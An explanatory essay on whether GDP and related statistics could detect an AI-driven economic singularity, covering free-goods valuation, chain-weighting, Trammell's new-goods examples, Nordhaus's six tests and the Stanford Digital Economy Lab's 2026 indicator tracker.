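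The adjustments for earlier technologies are substantial, especially for software. Adjusted US TFP was 11.3% above the official level by the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it by the end of 2017. The estimated effects for AI itself were small but growing. Those estimates date from 2018, before generative AI, and companies have since had far more reason to reorganise.

### Free goods

Most people who use AI chatbots don't pay for them. Coyle and Poquiz cite figures from around May 2025 that imply only 15.5 million of OpenAI's roughly 400 million weekly users had a standard subscription. The accounts record the subscriptions as consumer spending, but nothing for what the other users receive.

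Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, propose a supplementary measure that includes such benefits (the B stands for benefits). It relies on a product's reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy it. GDP-B treats a new product as if, before its launch, it had been on sale at its reservation price. The launch then counts as a fall from that price to the actual one, which may be zero, and economists can calculate the gain to consumers as they would for any other price cut.

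The researchers estimated the value of free products by having people choose between keeping a service and accepting money to give it up for a month. The choices had real consequences, so participants had a reason to answer honestly. The results imply that Facebook added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to the growth of Americans' welfare from 2004 to 2017. Better smartphones added about 0.63 points a year, though part of that evidence came from a university laboratory in the Netherlands.

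Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson have since applied the same reasoning to generative AI. They found that American users would want an average of $98 to go without it for a month, according to Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Accounting for free goods in GDP, and the economic value of generative AI* (2025). With 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion a year, or 0.33% of US GDP. If most of that value appeared in the two years after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, counting it would have added about 0.16 percentage points a year to growth. Leaving it out would distort measured acceleration only if the yearly addition kept changing.

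Advertising pays for some free services and is already in GDP, but the researchers argue that what advertisers pay for people's attention is a poor measure of how much those people value the service. They add that users may also give their time and personal data, but the experiments allow for this because people consider both when deciding how much money they would need to give the service up.

Another objection is that GDP is meant to measure production, not welfare. The researchers agree, and offer GDP-B to supplement GDP rather than replace it. GDP-B could show that AI was making people's lives much better while output grew normally, but this would not be an economic singularity.

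GDP-B can also show a false acceleration in growth. Researchers can't go back and ask people in the 1920s what they would have paid for radio, so earlier free goods stay out of the series. If statisticians started adding free products in 2004, growth would appear to rise that year even if free products had been adding just as much value for decades.

### Doubts about missing output

Economists have blamed weak growth on missing output before. Productivity growth slowed in most rich countries after about 2004, while smartphones, search engines and social media were spreading, and some economists suspected that the statistics were missing the benefits. In the lecture slides *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) counts slowdowns in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In Australia, growth in output per hour fell from 2.2% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.2% in 2005–21.

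Korinek and McKelvey accept the conclusion of two earlier studies, one by David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf and the other by Syverson alone. Both found that mismeasurement was real but too small to explain the slowdown, and that it didn't match the slowdown's pattern across countries. Statisticians also had trouble measuring computers and software before 2004, so missing output could explain the slowdown only if they had started missing much more of it each year at about the time growth fell.

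Unrecorded investment doesn't easily explain the slowdown either. The gap between adjusted and official TFP widened from 11.3% to 15.9% in the 13 years after 2004, so official TFP growth was about 0.3 percentage points a year too low. If the first 11.3% built up over less than about 35 years, the yearly understatement was larger before 2004 than after it, and correcting for it would make the slowdown bigger.

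Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve find that AI's effect on US productivity has been small so far and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. Most companies use AI lightly or not at all. On this view, the simplest reason that AI barely appears in GDP is that it hasn't yet changed much of the economy.

Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that AI mismeasurement is already large enough to change the headline figures materially. They worry that AI may differ from earlier technologies. The internet made people more productive or more entertained, so its benefits were limited by how much time people had to use it. AI that replaces workers has no such limit. But much of its output would be things that customers already pay for, and the accounts would count those. Korinek and McKelvey themselves expect that GDP might then rise abruptly, as AI began to compete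 with human wages and its price stopped falling so fast.

Missing output is therefore a serious problem mainly for the earliest signals. An error of a few tenths of a percentage point in measured growth could hide the first decade of Nordhaus's simulated path, in which growth rises by about 0.1 points a year, but it would be too small to obscure growth of 20%.

### The 2025 accounting standards

Countries compile GDP according to an international rulebook, the System of National Accounts, which the United Nations updated in 2025. Coyle and Poquiz describe two changes that bear on AI. The new edition lists AI as a separate type of software, which should eventually make investment in it easier to see. It also treats data as an asset, so when a company builds up a large collection of data, that will count as investment.

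Few companies sell their data, so statisticians will value most of it by adding up what it cost to produce. AI could make this method inaccurate. If AI halves the cost of assembling the same data, the recorded value also falls by half unless the price index falls too. The rulebook also leaves difficult practical questions open, including how to construct price indexes for AI and how quickly AI software loses its value. Coyle and Poquiz call the changes "small steps in the right direction".

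The IMF updated its rules for recording trade at the same time. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's sales abroad now clearly count as American exports under these rules, even when the chips never enter the United States. Earlier rules implied this, but the BEA didn't adopt that part. It lacked the data, and critics objected that counting foreign production as American exports would undermine efforts to bring manufacturing home. Epoch AI suggests avoiding the political problem by counting Nvidia's markup as an export of intellectual property, although that would depart from the international standard.

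The BEA took five years to adopt the previous United Nations update. A similar delay would postpone the new rules until about 2030, and Highfill and colleagues expect that collecting new data on AI would also take many years. Statisticians will then have to apply the changes to past years too. Otherwise, output that had been missing for years would enter GDP all at once and look like a sudden burst of growth.

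## Why measured growth could stay slow while technology races ahead

Measured GDP growth could stay slow during a technological explosion even if statisticians knew every price and quantity in the economy. They would still have to combine the growth of unlike things, such as computers and haircuts, into one number, and their method gives less and less weight to anything whose share of people's spending is shrinking.

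### How statisticians combine different goods

The simplest method is to pick a base year and value every year's output at the base year's prices. The United States did this until 1996, and *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan, 2000) shows why it stopped. By this method, US growth in 1998 was 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Computers had become far cheaper and people were buying far more of them, so 1970 prices made the computers of 1998 look like an enormous part of the economy. Growth at fixed prices also tends to accelerate over time, even if no single good's output is growing faster than before, so it is useless for detecting a singularity.

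Chain-weighting avoids this by comparing only neighbouring periods. The BEA takes the geometric mean of growth at the earlier and the later period's prices, then links these growth rates into a chain. The result is very close to a weighted average:

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

Here gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i, and sᵢ is that good's share of spending. A good that makes up 20% of spending and grows by 10% adds two percentage points to GDP growth.

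Jones (2002), in *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, imagines an economy that makes only computers and oranges. Computer output grows by 10% a year, orange output doesn't grow, and people always spend half their money on each. Chain-weighted growth is a steady 5%, while growth measured at the first year's prices climbs towards 10%.

People may not keep spending half their money on computers as computers get cheaper. Computers' share of spending falls if the elasticity of substitution between the two products is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The table extends the example to these other elasticities.

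| Years since the start | GDP growth, elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 (the original example) | Elasticity 2 | Growth at first-year prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 5.0% | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 5.0% | 7.2% | 8.7% |
| 30 | 0.5% | 5.0% | 8.1% | 9.5% |

The economy produces the same computers and oranges in every column. With an elasticity of 0.5, computers become almost free and their share of spending falls from 50% to about 5%. GDP growth nearly stops, although computer output is growing as fast as ever.

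Measured growth can lag behind technology even when the improving sector starts out as most of the economy. *Violation of Invariance of Measurement for GDP Growth Rate and its Consequences* (2015) describes a sector that starts at 98% of the economy and raises its productivity by 5% a year for 98 years, a 119-fold increase. GDP rises by less than that because the sector's share shrinks, at a rate that depends on what people want to buy.

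Changing shares also affect growth acceleration directly:

g′ = (s₁g₁′ + s₂g₂′ + …) + (s₁′g₁ + s₂′g₂ + …)

The first bracket is the average acceleration of the individual goods. The second bracket is negative when people shift their spending towards slow-growing goods. If the shift is fast enough, GDP growth can stay flat or fall while the output of every good accelerates.

### Full automation followed by slow growth

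In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell gives an example in which machines have taken over all production and technology advances rapidly, but measured GDP growth stays slow.

The economy begins with one good, whose output grows by 2% a year. Each extra unit is worth less to people than the one before. In year 0, a technological advance automates everything and makes possible a second good, whose extra units are always worth the same. If each person consumes x₁ of the first good and x₂ of the second, utility (a number that ranks how well off people are) is ln x₁ + x₂.

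Productivity in both goods grows at 30% a year for the next 14 years. People already have one unit of the first good, and at that level another unit would be worth as much to them as a unit of the second. All the extra capacity therefore goes into the second good, whose output rises from zero to about 66 units. Both goods cost the same, so the first good's share of spending falls to 1/67.

Then productivity in making the second good stops growing, while productivity in making the first grows at 100% a year. Every time output of the first good doubles, the value of each unit halves, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. GDP therefore grows at 100% divided by 67, or about 1.5% a year.

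| | Before automation | Years 0 to 14 | After year 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the first good | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Output of the second good | None | Rises from 0 to 66 units | Stays at 66 units |
| First good's share of spending | 100% | Falls to 1.5% | 1.5% |
| GDP growth | 2% | 30% | 1.5% |

(These rates compound continuously, so 30% for 14 years multiplies output by about 67, and the first good more than doubles every year at the end.)

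Without the second good, GDP growth would have risen from 2% to 30% and then to 100%, but people would have been worse off. By year 14, utility is about 66 with the second good and ln 67, or 4.2, without it. After that, utility rises by one a year in both cases, so people in the economy with the second good stay better off permanently, even though its GDP growth is only 1.5%.

The example only partly undermines GDP as an early signal. Growth would exceed even Davidson's 30% threshold for fourteen years, so nobody would miss the start of the explosion. But when growth fell to 1.5% in year 15, an observer would wrongly conclude that the explosion had ended.

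### New goods that keep arriving

Measured growth could avoid a surge entirely only if new goods drew spending away from old ones as fast as production of the old ones sped up. Trammell (2026) constructs such an economy in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*.

This economy has an endless series of goods. Productivity in each one follows the hyperbolic path g′ = g² and becomes infinite on a set date, when the good becomes free. The dates are staggered, and people can get only so much benefit from any one good. They take as much as they like of the free goods, which have no weight in GDP, and spend their money on goods that are close to becoming free. Productivity in every good is accelerating, but GDP growth is constant because spending keeps moving to goods that are harder to make. Growth is 400% a year in this example, but it would be 2% if the goods became free 200 times more slowly.

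Books work a little like this. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they want, but readers spend their money on new books. Trammell tentatively suggests that this kind of process helps explain why growth in the leading economies has been so steady.

Productivity in making new goods may grow slowly for two reasons. If a fixed number of researchers could raise productivity in one good by 5% a year, spreading them over five goods would raise productivity in each by only 1%. Producers also make new goods in small numbers at first, so they have less chance to learn from making them. But some new goods improve quickly, as semiconductors have compared with musical performances. And the number of researchers is no longer fixed once AI can do research.

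### Growth that depends on the order of events

Chain-weighted growth is also path dependent, meaning that the total depends on the order in which changes happen. Suppose food output and the number of concerts each grow by 10%, but in different years. At first, food takes 80% of spending and concerts take 20%. Once people have more food, its share falls to 70%, whereas extra concerts leave the shares unchanged. If food grows first, GDP rises by 8% and then by 3%. If concerts grow first, it rises by 2% and then by 8%. Total growth is about 11% in the first case and 10% in the second, even though the economy ends up with the same amount of food and the same number of concerts.

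In general, path dependence disappears only if everyone has the same unchanging preferences and those preferences are homothetic, meaning that people divide their budgets in the same proportions however rich they are. Real preferences aren't homothetic, since a starving person spends a much larger share on food than a billionaire does.

Trammell's main illustration is an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year, until someone invents the string quartet. The number of quartet performances grows by only 1% a year. People get less and less from extra food, so their spending gradually moves to quartets and GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. Eventually GDP is lower than it would have been without quartets, even though people have just as much food and some music too. If the quartets then disappear, GDP falls further. Measured GDP is then permanently lower than if nobody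 had invented the quartet, although people have the same amount of food either way.

In a 2025 interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagined two versions of the United States that are identical in 1950 and again in 2025, but in one of them the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Unless preferences meet the strict conditions above, measured growth between those years could take any value, depending on the order of events. *A geometrical imaging of the real gap between economies* (2017) gives a numerical example with a narrower range, in which three countries with the same starting and finishing conditions record growth of between 2% and 3.5% a year. Even that gap is about as large as the American productivity boom of the 1990s.

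### Baumol's cost disease and uncounted benefits

Trammell's argument resembles Baumol's cost disease, in which spending moves to existing goods whose productivity is hard to raise. The arithmetic is the same, and *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) calls the food and quartets case an example of Baumol's disease. But in Trammell's examples, machines can already make everything, and the slow goods are new. In debates about AI, the slow good is usually something machines can't yet do, so the common reply that they will eventually learn to do it doesn't answer Trammell's argument. The two versions also need different evidence, because a list of tasks that AI still can't do is good evidence about existing bottlenecks but can't show how fast output of goods that nobody has invented will grow.

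The argument also differs from the usual complaint that GDP leaves out some of the benefit of new goods, a benefit that GDP-B tries to add. In the 2025 example, the second good is priced just high enough at launch that nobody buys it, so there is no missing benefit to add.

### Whether a jump in AI would leave GDP smooth

The AI researcher John Wentworth argues in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) that real GDP would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI. US real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960, yet Wentworth guesses that the equivalent of a laptop or a smartphone would have cost at least a hundred years' income in 1960. Both can be true because real GDP values past output at recent prices, at which transistors are almost worthless and houses are very valuable. Long-run growth therefore mostly reflects the goods that technology has changed least. After a jump in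 AI, the new prices would give most weight to whatever AI hadn't made cheaper, such as paintings by the old masters. For this reason, Wentworth thinks that smooth GDP growth in the past is no evidence that AI will advance smoothly.

Measured growth can depend heavily on which prices are used to value output. For example, an economy makes three units of apples and three of brass, all priced at $1 per unit. The price of brass then falls to 10 cents and its output rises to 15 units, while the price and output of apples stay the same. GDP triples at the old prices but grows by only 36% at the new ones.

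Wentworth acknowledges that the BEA has used chain-weighting since 1996 but thinks the long-run conclusion is much the same. For early warning, though, chain-weighting makes a large difference. It gives growth of 102% in the apples and brass example, and later price changes wouldn't remove that growth from the record. Wentworth also accepts that a dramatic boom in one sector can raise chained GDP for a few years before prices fall far enough to reduce the sector's weight, and those are the years when a warning would be useful. Wentworth's argument is a good reason not to infer smooth technological progress from smooth GDP growth, but it doesn't show that a sudden jump in the output of goods people spend heavily on would be invisible in GDP.

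Wentworth and Trammell disagree about using old prices to measure GDP. Wentworth considers GDP at 1960 prices the best version of GDP for judging how strange the present would look to someone from 1960, though not for judging how much better off people are. Trammell rejects fixed base-year weights altogether. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, GDP at the old prices would be enormous, but the economy wouldn't have exploded in any meaningful sense. The 37.4% growth rate for 1998 supports Trammell, since few Americans would have said their economy grew by more than a third that year.

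### Why fast growth would probably still appear

In 2025, Trammell thought it much more likely than not that sufficiently advanced AI would eventually push world growth above the 10% or so a year that several East Asian economies have sustained while catching up. In the 2026 essay, Trammell gives roughly even odds that growth peaks at no more than ten times its current rate, mostly because of a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, holds growth back permanently. Ten times the current rate would be 20% to 30% a year, so many of the slower outcomes would still be easy to see in GDP.

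The strongest reason to expect fast growth is that machines could build more machines. If robots make everything, each robot can build A robots a year, and society puts a fraction s of its output into building them, then

g = sA

If s is 10% and A is 5, output grows by 50% a year. Trammell argues that the physical limit on A is very high, noting that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year.

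Investment also helps fast-growing goods keep their share of GDP. A family may want only so many computers, but firms will keep buying machines as long as the machines earn more than they cost. Jones found that equipment and software rose from about 6% of US GDP in 1950 to about 10% in 2000, in current dollars, even though their relative price fell very rapidly. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI followed the same pattern, with spending more than doubling each year despite steep falls in price. But firms ultimately invest to sell something, so their demand for machines could also fade if people had enough of everything the machines made.

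Buyers who insist on human workers for some tasks wouldn't necessarily prevent a surge either. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates how far GDP could rise if machines could do unlimited amounts of every other task. If people reserve a quarter of all tasks for humans and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one third, GDP still rises eightfold. In the case the paper describes as more realistic, with 10% of tasks reserved and an elasticity of about 0.7, GDP rises about 3,200-fold, equivalent to growth of 31% a year for 30 years.

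These figures are a stronger reply to the Baumol argument than to Trammell's. Erdil and Besiroglu assume a fixed list of goods and homothetic preferences, so GDP tracks utility perfectly in their calculation. They also point out that AI systems might own property and buy things. GDP would then depend partly on what those systems wanted, and they might not care whether a human had done the work.

### What flat growth can rule out

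GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of different kinds of final output, weighted by their shares of spending, so it limits how fast any one of them can be growing. If GDP grows by 3% in a year and no kind of final output shrinks, a good that accounts for 30% of spending can't grow by more than 10%, and one that accounts for 10% can't grow by more than 30%. But output of a good that accounts for 1% of spending could quadruple that year.

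If the underlying data are right, flat GDP growth rules out explosive growth in anything that takes a large share of spending, including a large boom in robots building robots. It can't rule out explosive growth in something small, or in something so cheap that people no longer spend much on it. Erdil and Besiroglu note that energy use, chip production and military strength could all grow explosively while GDP didn't. Trammell suggests tracking energy consumption to see how quickly civilisation is using up the resources available to it.

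### Growth without a matching gain in welfare

GDP could also surge without making people much better off. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell describes a Mongol economy whose only product is horses. As the number of horses rises without limit, so does GDP, but people may never live as well as a middle-class American does today. A government could even raise GDP growth by making people worse off. It could ban quartets in the quartet economy, or ban beach rentals in a highly automated economy whose growth is held back by a shortage of natural beaches. Either ban would remove a slow-growing item from GDP.

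Trammell and Jones try to measure welfare separately, using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money for a lower risk of death. People will pay more to stay alive if their lives are better or if money matters less to them. Subtracting the second effect gives

growth in lifetime utility = growth in VSL + rate of time preference − interest rate

The rate of time preference is how much people discount the future simply because it is later. For the United States from 1940 to 2024, the main estimate of growth in lifetime utility is 6.0% + 1% − 4.7%, or 2.3% a year. Over the whole period, that is a more than fivefold rise, compared with roughly a doubling by conventional methods.

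The result is very sensitive to the interest rate. Trammell and Jones calculate that if the correct rate were four percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, lifetime utility would have fallen by more than half since 1940. Even in their main estimate, it fell by 0.5% a year between 1980 and 2024, so the method can't yet show whether a surge in GDP is making people better off.

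## Testing several statistics at once: Nordhaus's six tests and Stanford's tracker

Growth can speed up for many reasons, but few of them would also raise the share of income that goes to owners of machines. Nordhaus therefore chose six statistics that should all change as a singularity approaches, and hoped economists would use them to keep "a running scoreboard". In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched a similar scoreboard with twelve indicators.

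Nordhaus's tests use American data and follow from the growth model in which cheap machines replace labour. Two of the six weakly supported the idea that a singularity is approaching, but even those put it about a century away.

| Test | What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | The elasticity is above 1 | Estimates on both sides of 1 | Ambiguous | – |
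| Productivity | Growth speeds up | Growth peaked in the 1950s | Negative | – |
| Capital share | Rises towards 100% | A rise of almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive | 100 years, give or take 20 |
| Capital-output ratio | Rises faster and faster | A slow fall | Negative | – |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | A slow rise | Positive | More than 100 years |
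| Mismeasurement | Productivity speeds up outside information technology | No general speed-up | Negative | – |

### The six tests

**Substitution.** Growth in Nordhaus's model rises without limit only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. Of the studies Nordhaus reviews, one puts the elasticity at 0.7 for American manufacturing, another puts it at about 1.25, and a 2008 survey of the literature favours a value below 1. Nordhaus's own estimate for US nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2014 is 1.08 assuming new technology helps capital and labour equally, but 0.66 if the calculation allows technology to increasingly favour one of them over time.

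Later work makes this test even less useful. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that when growth has to come from accumulating capital alone, the elasticity may need to be well above 1. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy that reaches infinite output in finite time even though the elasticity between tasks makes capital and labour complements at any given moment. Data keep making capital more productive, and because machines can fully replace workers within each task, this eventually outweighs the complementarity between tasks. An elasticity below 1 would be falsely reassuring in that economy, as in Jones and Tonetti's.

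**Productivity.** Growth in US TFP, measured by decade since 1890, looks like an inverted U. Nordhaus calls this decidedly negative, but also warns that a rise in productivity growth would be weak evidence because it could have other causes. Recent US figures are an example. CSIS calculates that labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–19, while output growth barely changed, which raises output per hour. But capital also grew more slowly, and firms replacing workers with machines should have needed more of it.

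**Capital share.** The share of US income that doesn't go to labour has risen by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, or 0.42 points in nonfarm businesses. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when this share reaches 80%. At 0.47 points a year, the US share would reach that level around 2100. Newer data for nonfarm businesses give a similar date. Their share was 47.3% of output in the third quarter of 2026, and at 0.42 points a year it would reach 80% around 2105.

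The **capital-output ratio** is the stock of machines, buildings and other capital divided by a year's output, both adjusted for price changes. Nordhaus expected it to rise faster and faster before a singularity. It fell by 0.5% a year from 1960 to 1990, by 1.2% a year in the 1990s and by 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012. The ratio of computer capital to output rose by 21% a year in the 1990s and 6% a year after 2000, but computers were too small a part of the capital stock to raise the overall ratio.

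**Information capital.** Nordhaus counts information-processing equipment, such as computers, and intellectual property, such as software and research, as information capital. Together they made up 4.6% of private capital in 1960, 9.1% in 1990 and 10.1% in 2012. Nordhaus projects this share forward to 80%, although that threshold comes from capital's share of income and has no obvious connection with the make-up of the capital stock. Reaching 80% would take about 140 years if the share kept growing by the same percentage each year as it did from 1960 to 2012, but more than 600 if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points.

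**Mismeasurement.** If computers are improving much faster than official statistics show, an airline that uses them would get more done with what looks like the same equipment, so its measured TFP would grow faster. Nordhaus looked for this effect in industry data for 1987–2014. Computers and electronics stood out, with TFP growth of 7.6% a year, but that growth slowed from 11.0% a year before 2000 to 4.5% afterwards. Other industries showed no general acceleration.

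That method can't detect missing improvements in products that consumers buy directly, so Nordhaus estimated those separately. Consumers' purchases of information technology were about 2.5% of GDP, and he considers 10 percentage points a year an upper bound on how much statisticians underestimated productivity growth in those products. Nordhaus calculated in the 2017 draft that an error of that size would make measured total productivity growth too low by 0.025 points. This seems to be an arithmetic slip, since 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%, and an error of 0.25 points a year would not be trivial.

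Nordhaus also tested consumer demand, using 89 categories of spending. Spending shifted slightly away from the products that were getting cheaper fastest, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1% a year.

### The 2021 article

The results above come from a draft dated January 2017. The *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published the article in 2021, with much the same conclusion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which cites the published version, also puts 20% growth at least 100 years away. The 2021 article's introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, calls the conclusion "tentative" and adds that the tests can give early warning.

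Some of the article's data were already years old when it was published. In Nordhaus's archive, *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the capital-stock spreadsheet was last changed in June 2014 and the main productivity spreadsheet in September 2019. The data for the tests that use the capital stock therefore probably end around 2012 or 2013, a decade before the boom in AI data centres.

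*Are we approaching the singularity?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the article, adds two predictions: that capital should become very cheap and that wages should grow faster and faster. It reports that prices of capital other than computers were falling only slowly. The 2017 draft shows growth in real pay slowing from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% a year from 2000 to 2013.

### Whether slow trends can show a threshold coming

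The main objection to Nordhaus's estimate of a century is that it assumes the trends will continue at their present pace, whereas a singularity is by definition a break from that pace. We can use Nordhaus's simulated economy to check how much this matters. Suppose an observer in year 10 of the simulation draws a straight line through the first ten years of data.

| | Year 0 | Year 10 | Threshold | Date predicted by a straight line | Date in the simulation |
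|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share | 33% | 40% | 80% | About year 66 | About year 57 |
| Growth rate | 5.0% | 6.1% | 20% | About year 136 | About year 54 |

Extrapolating GDP growth gives a date for the singularity about 80 years too late. Extrapolating the capital share gives one only about nine years too late, because the share rises fairly steadily and growth does not. So if a singularity happened the way Nordhaus describes, the capital share would be a much better early indicator than GDP growth.

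The comparison also makes the American trend less reassuring. The simulated capital share rises by about 0.7 points a year in its first decade. The American share has been rising by 0.47 points a year, about two thirds as fast. If the two rises had the same cause, we would expect a slow trend like this in the early decades of a singularity.

The objection is stronger for singularities that happen in other ways. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes only when machines take over the last tasks that limit output, so earlier trends reveal little about when that will happen. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, GDP is already growing by 15.4% a year when the capital share is only about 55%. Anyone waiting for a capital share of 80% would miss that change.

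People who extrapolate other quantities also get much earlier dates. Davidson reports that Ajeya Cotra estimated that AI that drives world growth to 20–30% a year had about a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100.

One commenter in the forum discussion viewed the tests more favourably, accepting the results as evidence against an early singularity despite finding details of the model unconvincing. The commenter thought Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a strongly opinionated model of technological change. Based on economic arguments of this kind alone, the commenter would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but still saw a meaningful chance of an early one.

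Nordhaus's tests can still be useful without predicting a date. They can alert people to a change that has already started, if somebody keeps checking them and reacts when they change. Stanford's researchers decided to do roughly that.

### Stanford's tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) announced its AI Economic Indicators on 10 June. One part uses payroll records to follow employment in occupations exposed to AI, and another follows how many people and firms use AI. The part based on Nordhaus's work began as the *Takeoff Tracker* and had become the *Transformation Tracker* by July. Erik Brynjolfsson directs the lab, and Philip Trammell is on the research team.

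The researchers kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, the capital share and information capital's share. They dropped the elasticity of substitution because consistent, up-to-date estimates are difficult to produce and interpret. They dropped mismeasurement because output missing from the national accounts is hard to track regularly, though they plan to add an indicator based on GDP-B.

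They dropped the capital-output ratio, which Nordhaus expected to rise, because they aren't sure which way it would move. Capital might accumulate before automation raised output much, which would increase the ratio. But once machines could run the economy, each unit of capital would produce more and more, and the ratio would fall.

The disagreement is partly about units. Nordhaus measures capital in efficiency units, so a computer that is twice as good counts as twice as much capital. In the simulated economy, the ratio of capital to output rises when capital is measured this way, but falls when capital is measured by how much output people gave up to build it.

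| Year of the simulation | GDP growth | Yearly change in the capital-output ratio, counting better machines as more capital | Yearly change without counting quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | +10.0% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 7.7% | +8.3% | −1.7% |
| 40 | 12.8% | +6.9% | −3.1% |
| 60 | 25.8% | +5.3% | −4.7% |

Official capital stocks adjust for some quality improvements, but probably not all. The measured ratio could therefore rise, fall or stay flat during the same singularity, depending on how well statisticians measured machine quality. Even with full adjustment, the ratio's percentage growth slows as the singularity approaches. Stanford's researchers seem right to leave it out.

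They added output growth, labour productivity growth, two measures of energy use, and real interest rates, which should rise if people expect to be much richer. They also added a measure of how close machines are to reproducing themselves.

### The network-adjusted capital share

A factory with no workers may still depend on suppliers that employ thousands. The network-adjusted private capital share therefore measures how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain.

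Suppose somebody buys a robot for $100.

| Company | Revenue | Paid to suppliers | Paid to workers | Left for owners of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | $100 | $40 | $30 | $30 |
| Parts maker | $40 | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| Metal producer | $10 | – | $4 | $6 |
| Total | | | $44 | $56 |

The network-adjusted capital share is 56%. If the robot maker replaced all its workers with machines and kept the $30 it now pays them, capital's share of the income earned inside that company would be 100%, but the network-adjusted share would be only 86%, because the parts maker and the metal producer would still employ people.

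Real supply chains contain loops, since metal producers also buy robots. Economists handle this with one equation for each industry:

c = k + a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …

Here c is the industry's network-adjusted capital share, and k is the fraction of its revenue that goes directly to its own capital. Each a is the fraction that goes to one supplying industry, whose own network-adjusted share is the matching c. For the parts maker, k is 0.5 and a quarter of its revenue goes to the metal producer, whose share is 0.6, so c is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.65. For the robot maker, c is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.65, or 0.56. Solving all the equations together gives the shares even when industries buy from each other.

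If c reached 100%, no worker would be paid at any stage, and machines would be making more machines by themselves. Stanford tracks c for electronics manufacturing and the highest c in any industry.

This measure is closer to the mechanism of a singularity than the ordinary capital share is, but it can't show how fast growth would be. *AI industrial takeoff* uses similar tables of what industries buy from each other to calculate how quickly automated capital could reproduce itself, which depends on how much capital it takes to build each new machine. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) adds the financial condition that the automated part of the economy must generate enough saving to pay for its own expansion.

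In related work, two BEA economists, Samuels and Senel (2026), trace how much of American final spending goes directly and indirectly to different kinds of workers and capital. They find that investment relies heavily on workers without college degrees. Investment includes the machines and buildings that a self-reproducing economy would have to make, so this suggests that the economy is still far from reproducing itself without human labor.

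### How the tracker grades its indicators

The tracker places each indicator in one of four categories by comparing it with what might have happened if nothing had changed since 2010. The procedure has five steps.

1. The researchers convert indicators that are shares to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the share. A share can't exceed 100%, so a rise from 90% to 93% is about as significant on this scale as one from 50% to 60%.
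2. They fit a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The model allows for the fact that an unusually high year tends to follow another one.
3. They use a bootstrap, a method of estimating uncertainty by simulation. The fitted model generates many artificial histories, and the researchers fit a new trend to each one, because different luck in those years would have produced a different trend.
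4. They simulate values after 2019 for each artificial history. These simulations start from the trend's value in 2010 and keep it flat, instead of continuing the trend.
5. They compare the average of the latest year's real data with the simulated values.

A result at or below the 20th percentile of the simulations counts as contradictory evidence. One between the 20th and 80th is neutral, one from the 80th up to the 95th is mild evidence, and one at the 95th or higher is strong evidence.

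The update of 1 July 2026 shows two strong readings, four mild ones and six neutral ones.

| Indicator | Reading | Stanford's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not decisively outside its usual range |
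| Capital share | Strong | Still on its historical upward trend |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Highest network-adjusted capital share | Neutral | Flat, and below its peak earlier this century |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back at levels last seen in the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
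| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong | Still on its historical upward trend |
| Growth in primary energy use | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

Only the real interest rate's rating has changed since the June launch, from neutral to mild. The researchers see no decisive evidence of a transformation, and they warned at launch that even indicators consistent with explosive growth don't prove it is coming.

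The output indicator would be slow to react. Growth would have to reach about 4.5% to count as strong evidence, as it would when comparing a single year with a long-run average of 2%. The lab chose direct measures of economic impact over "more leading, speculative indicators", so the tracker is better suited to confirming that a transformation has begun than to predicting one, though interest rates and the capital share may be exceptions.

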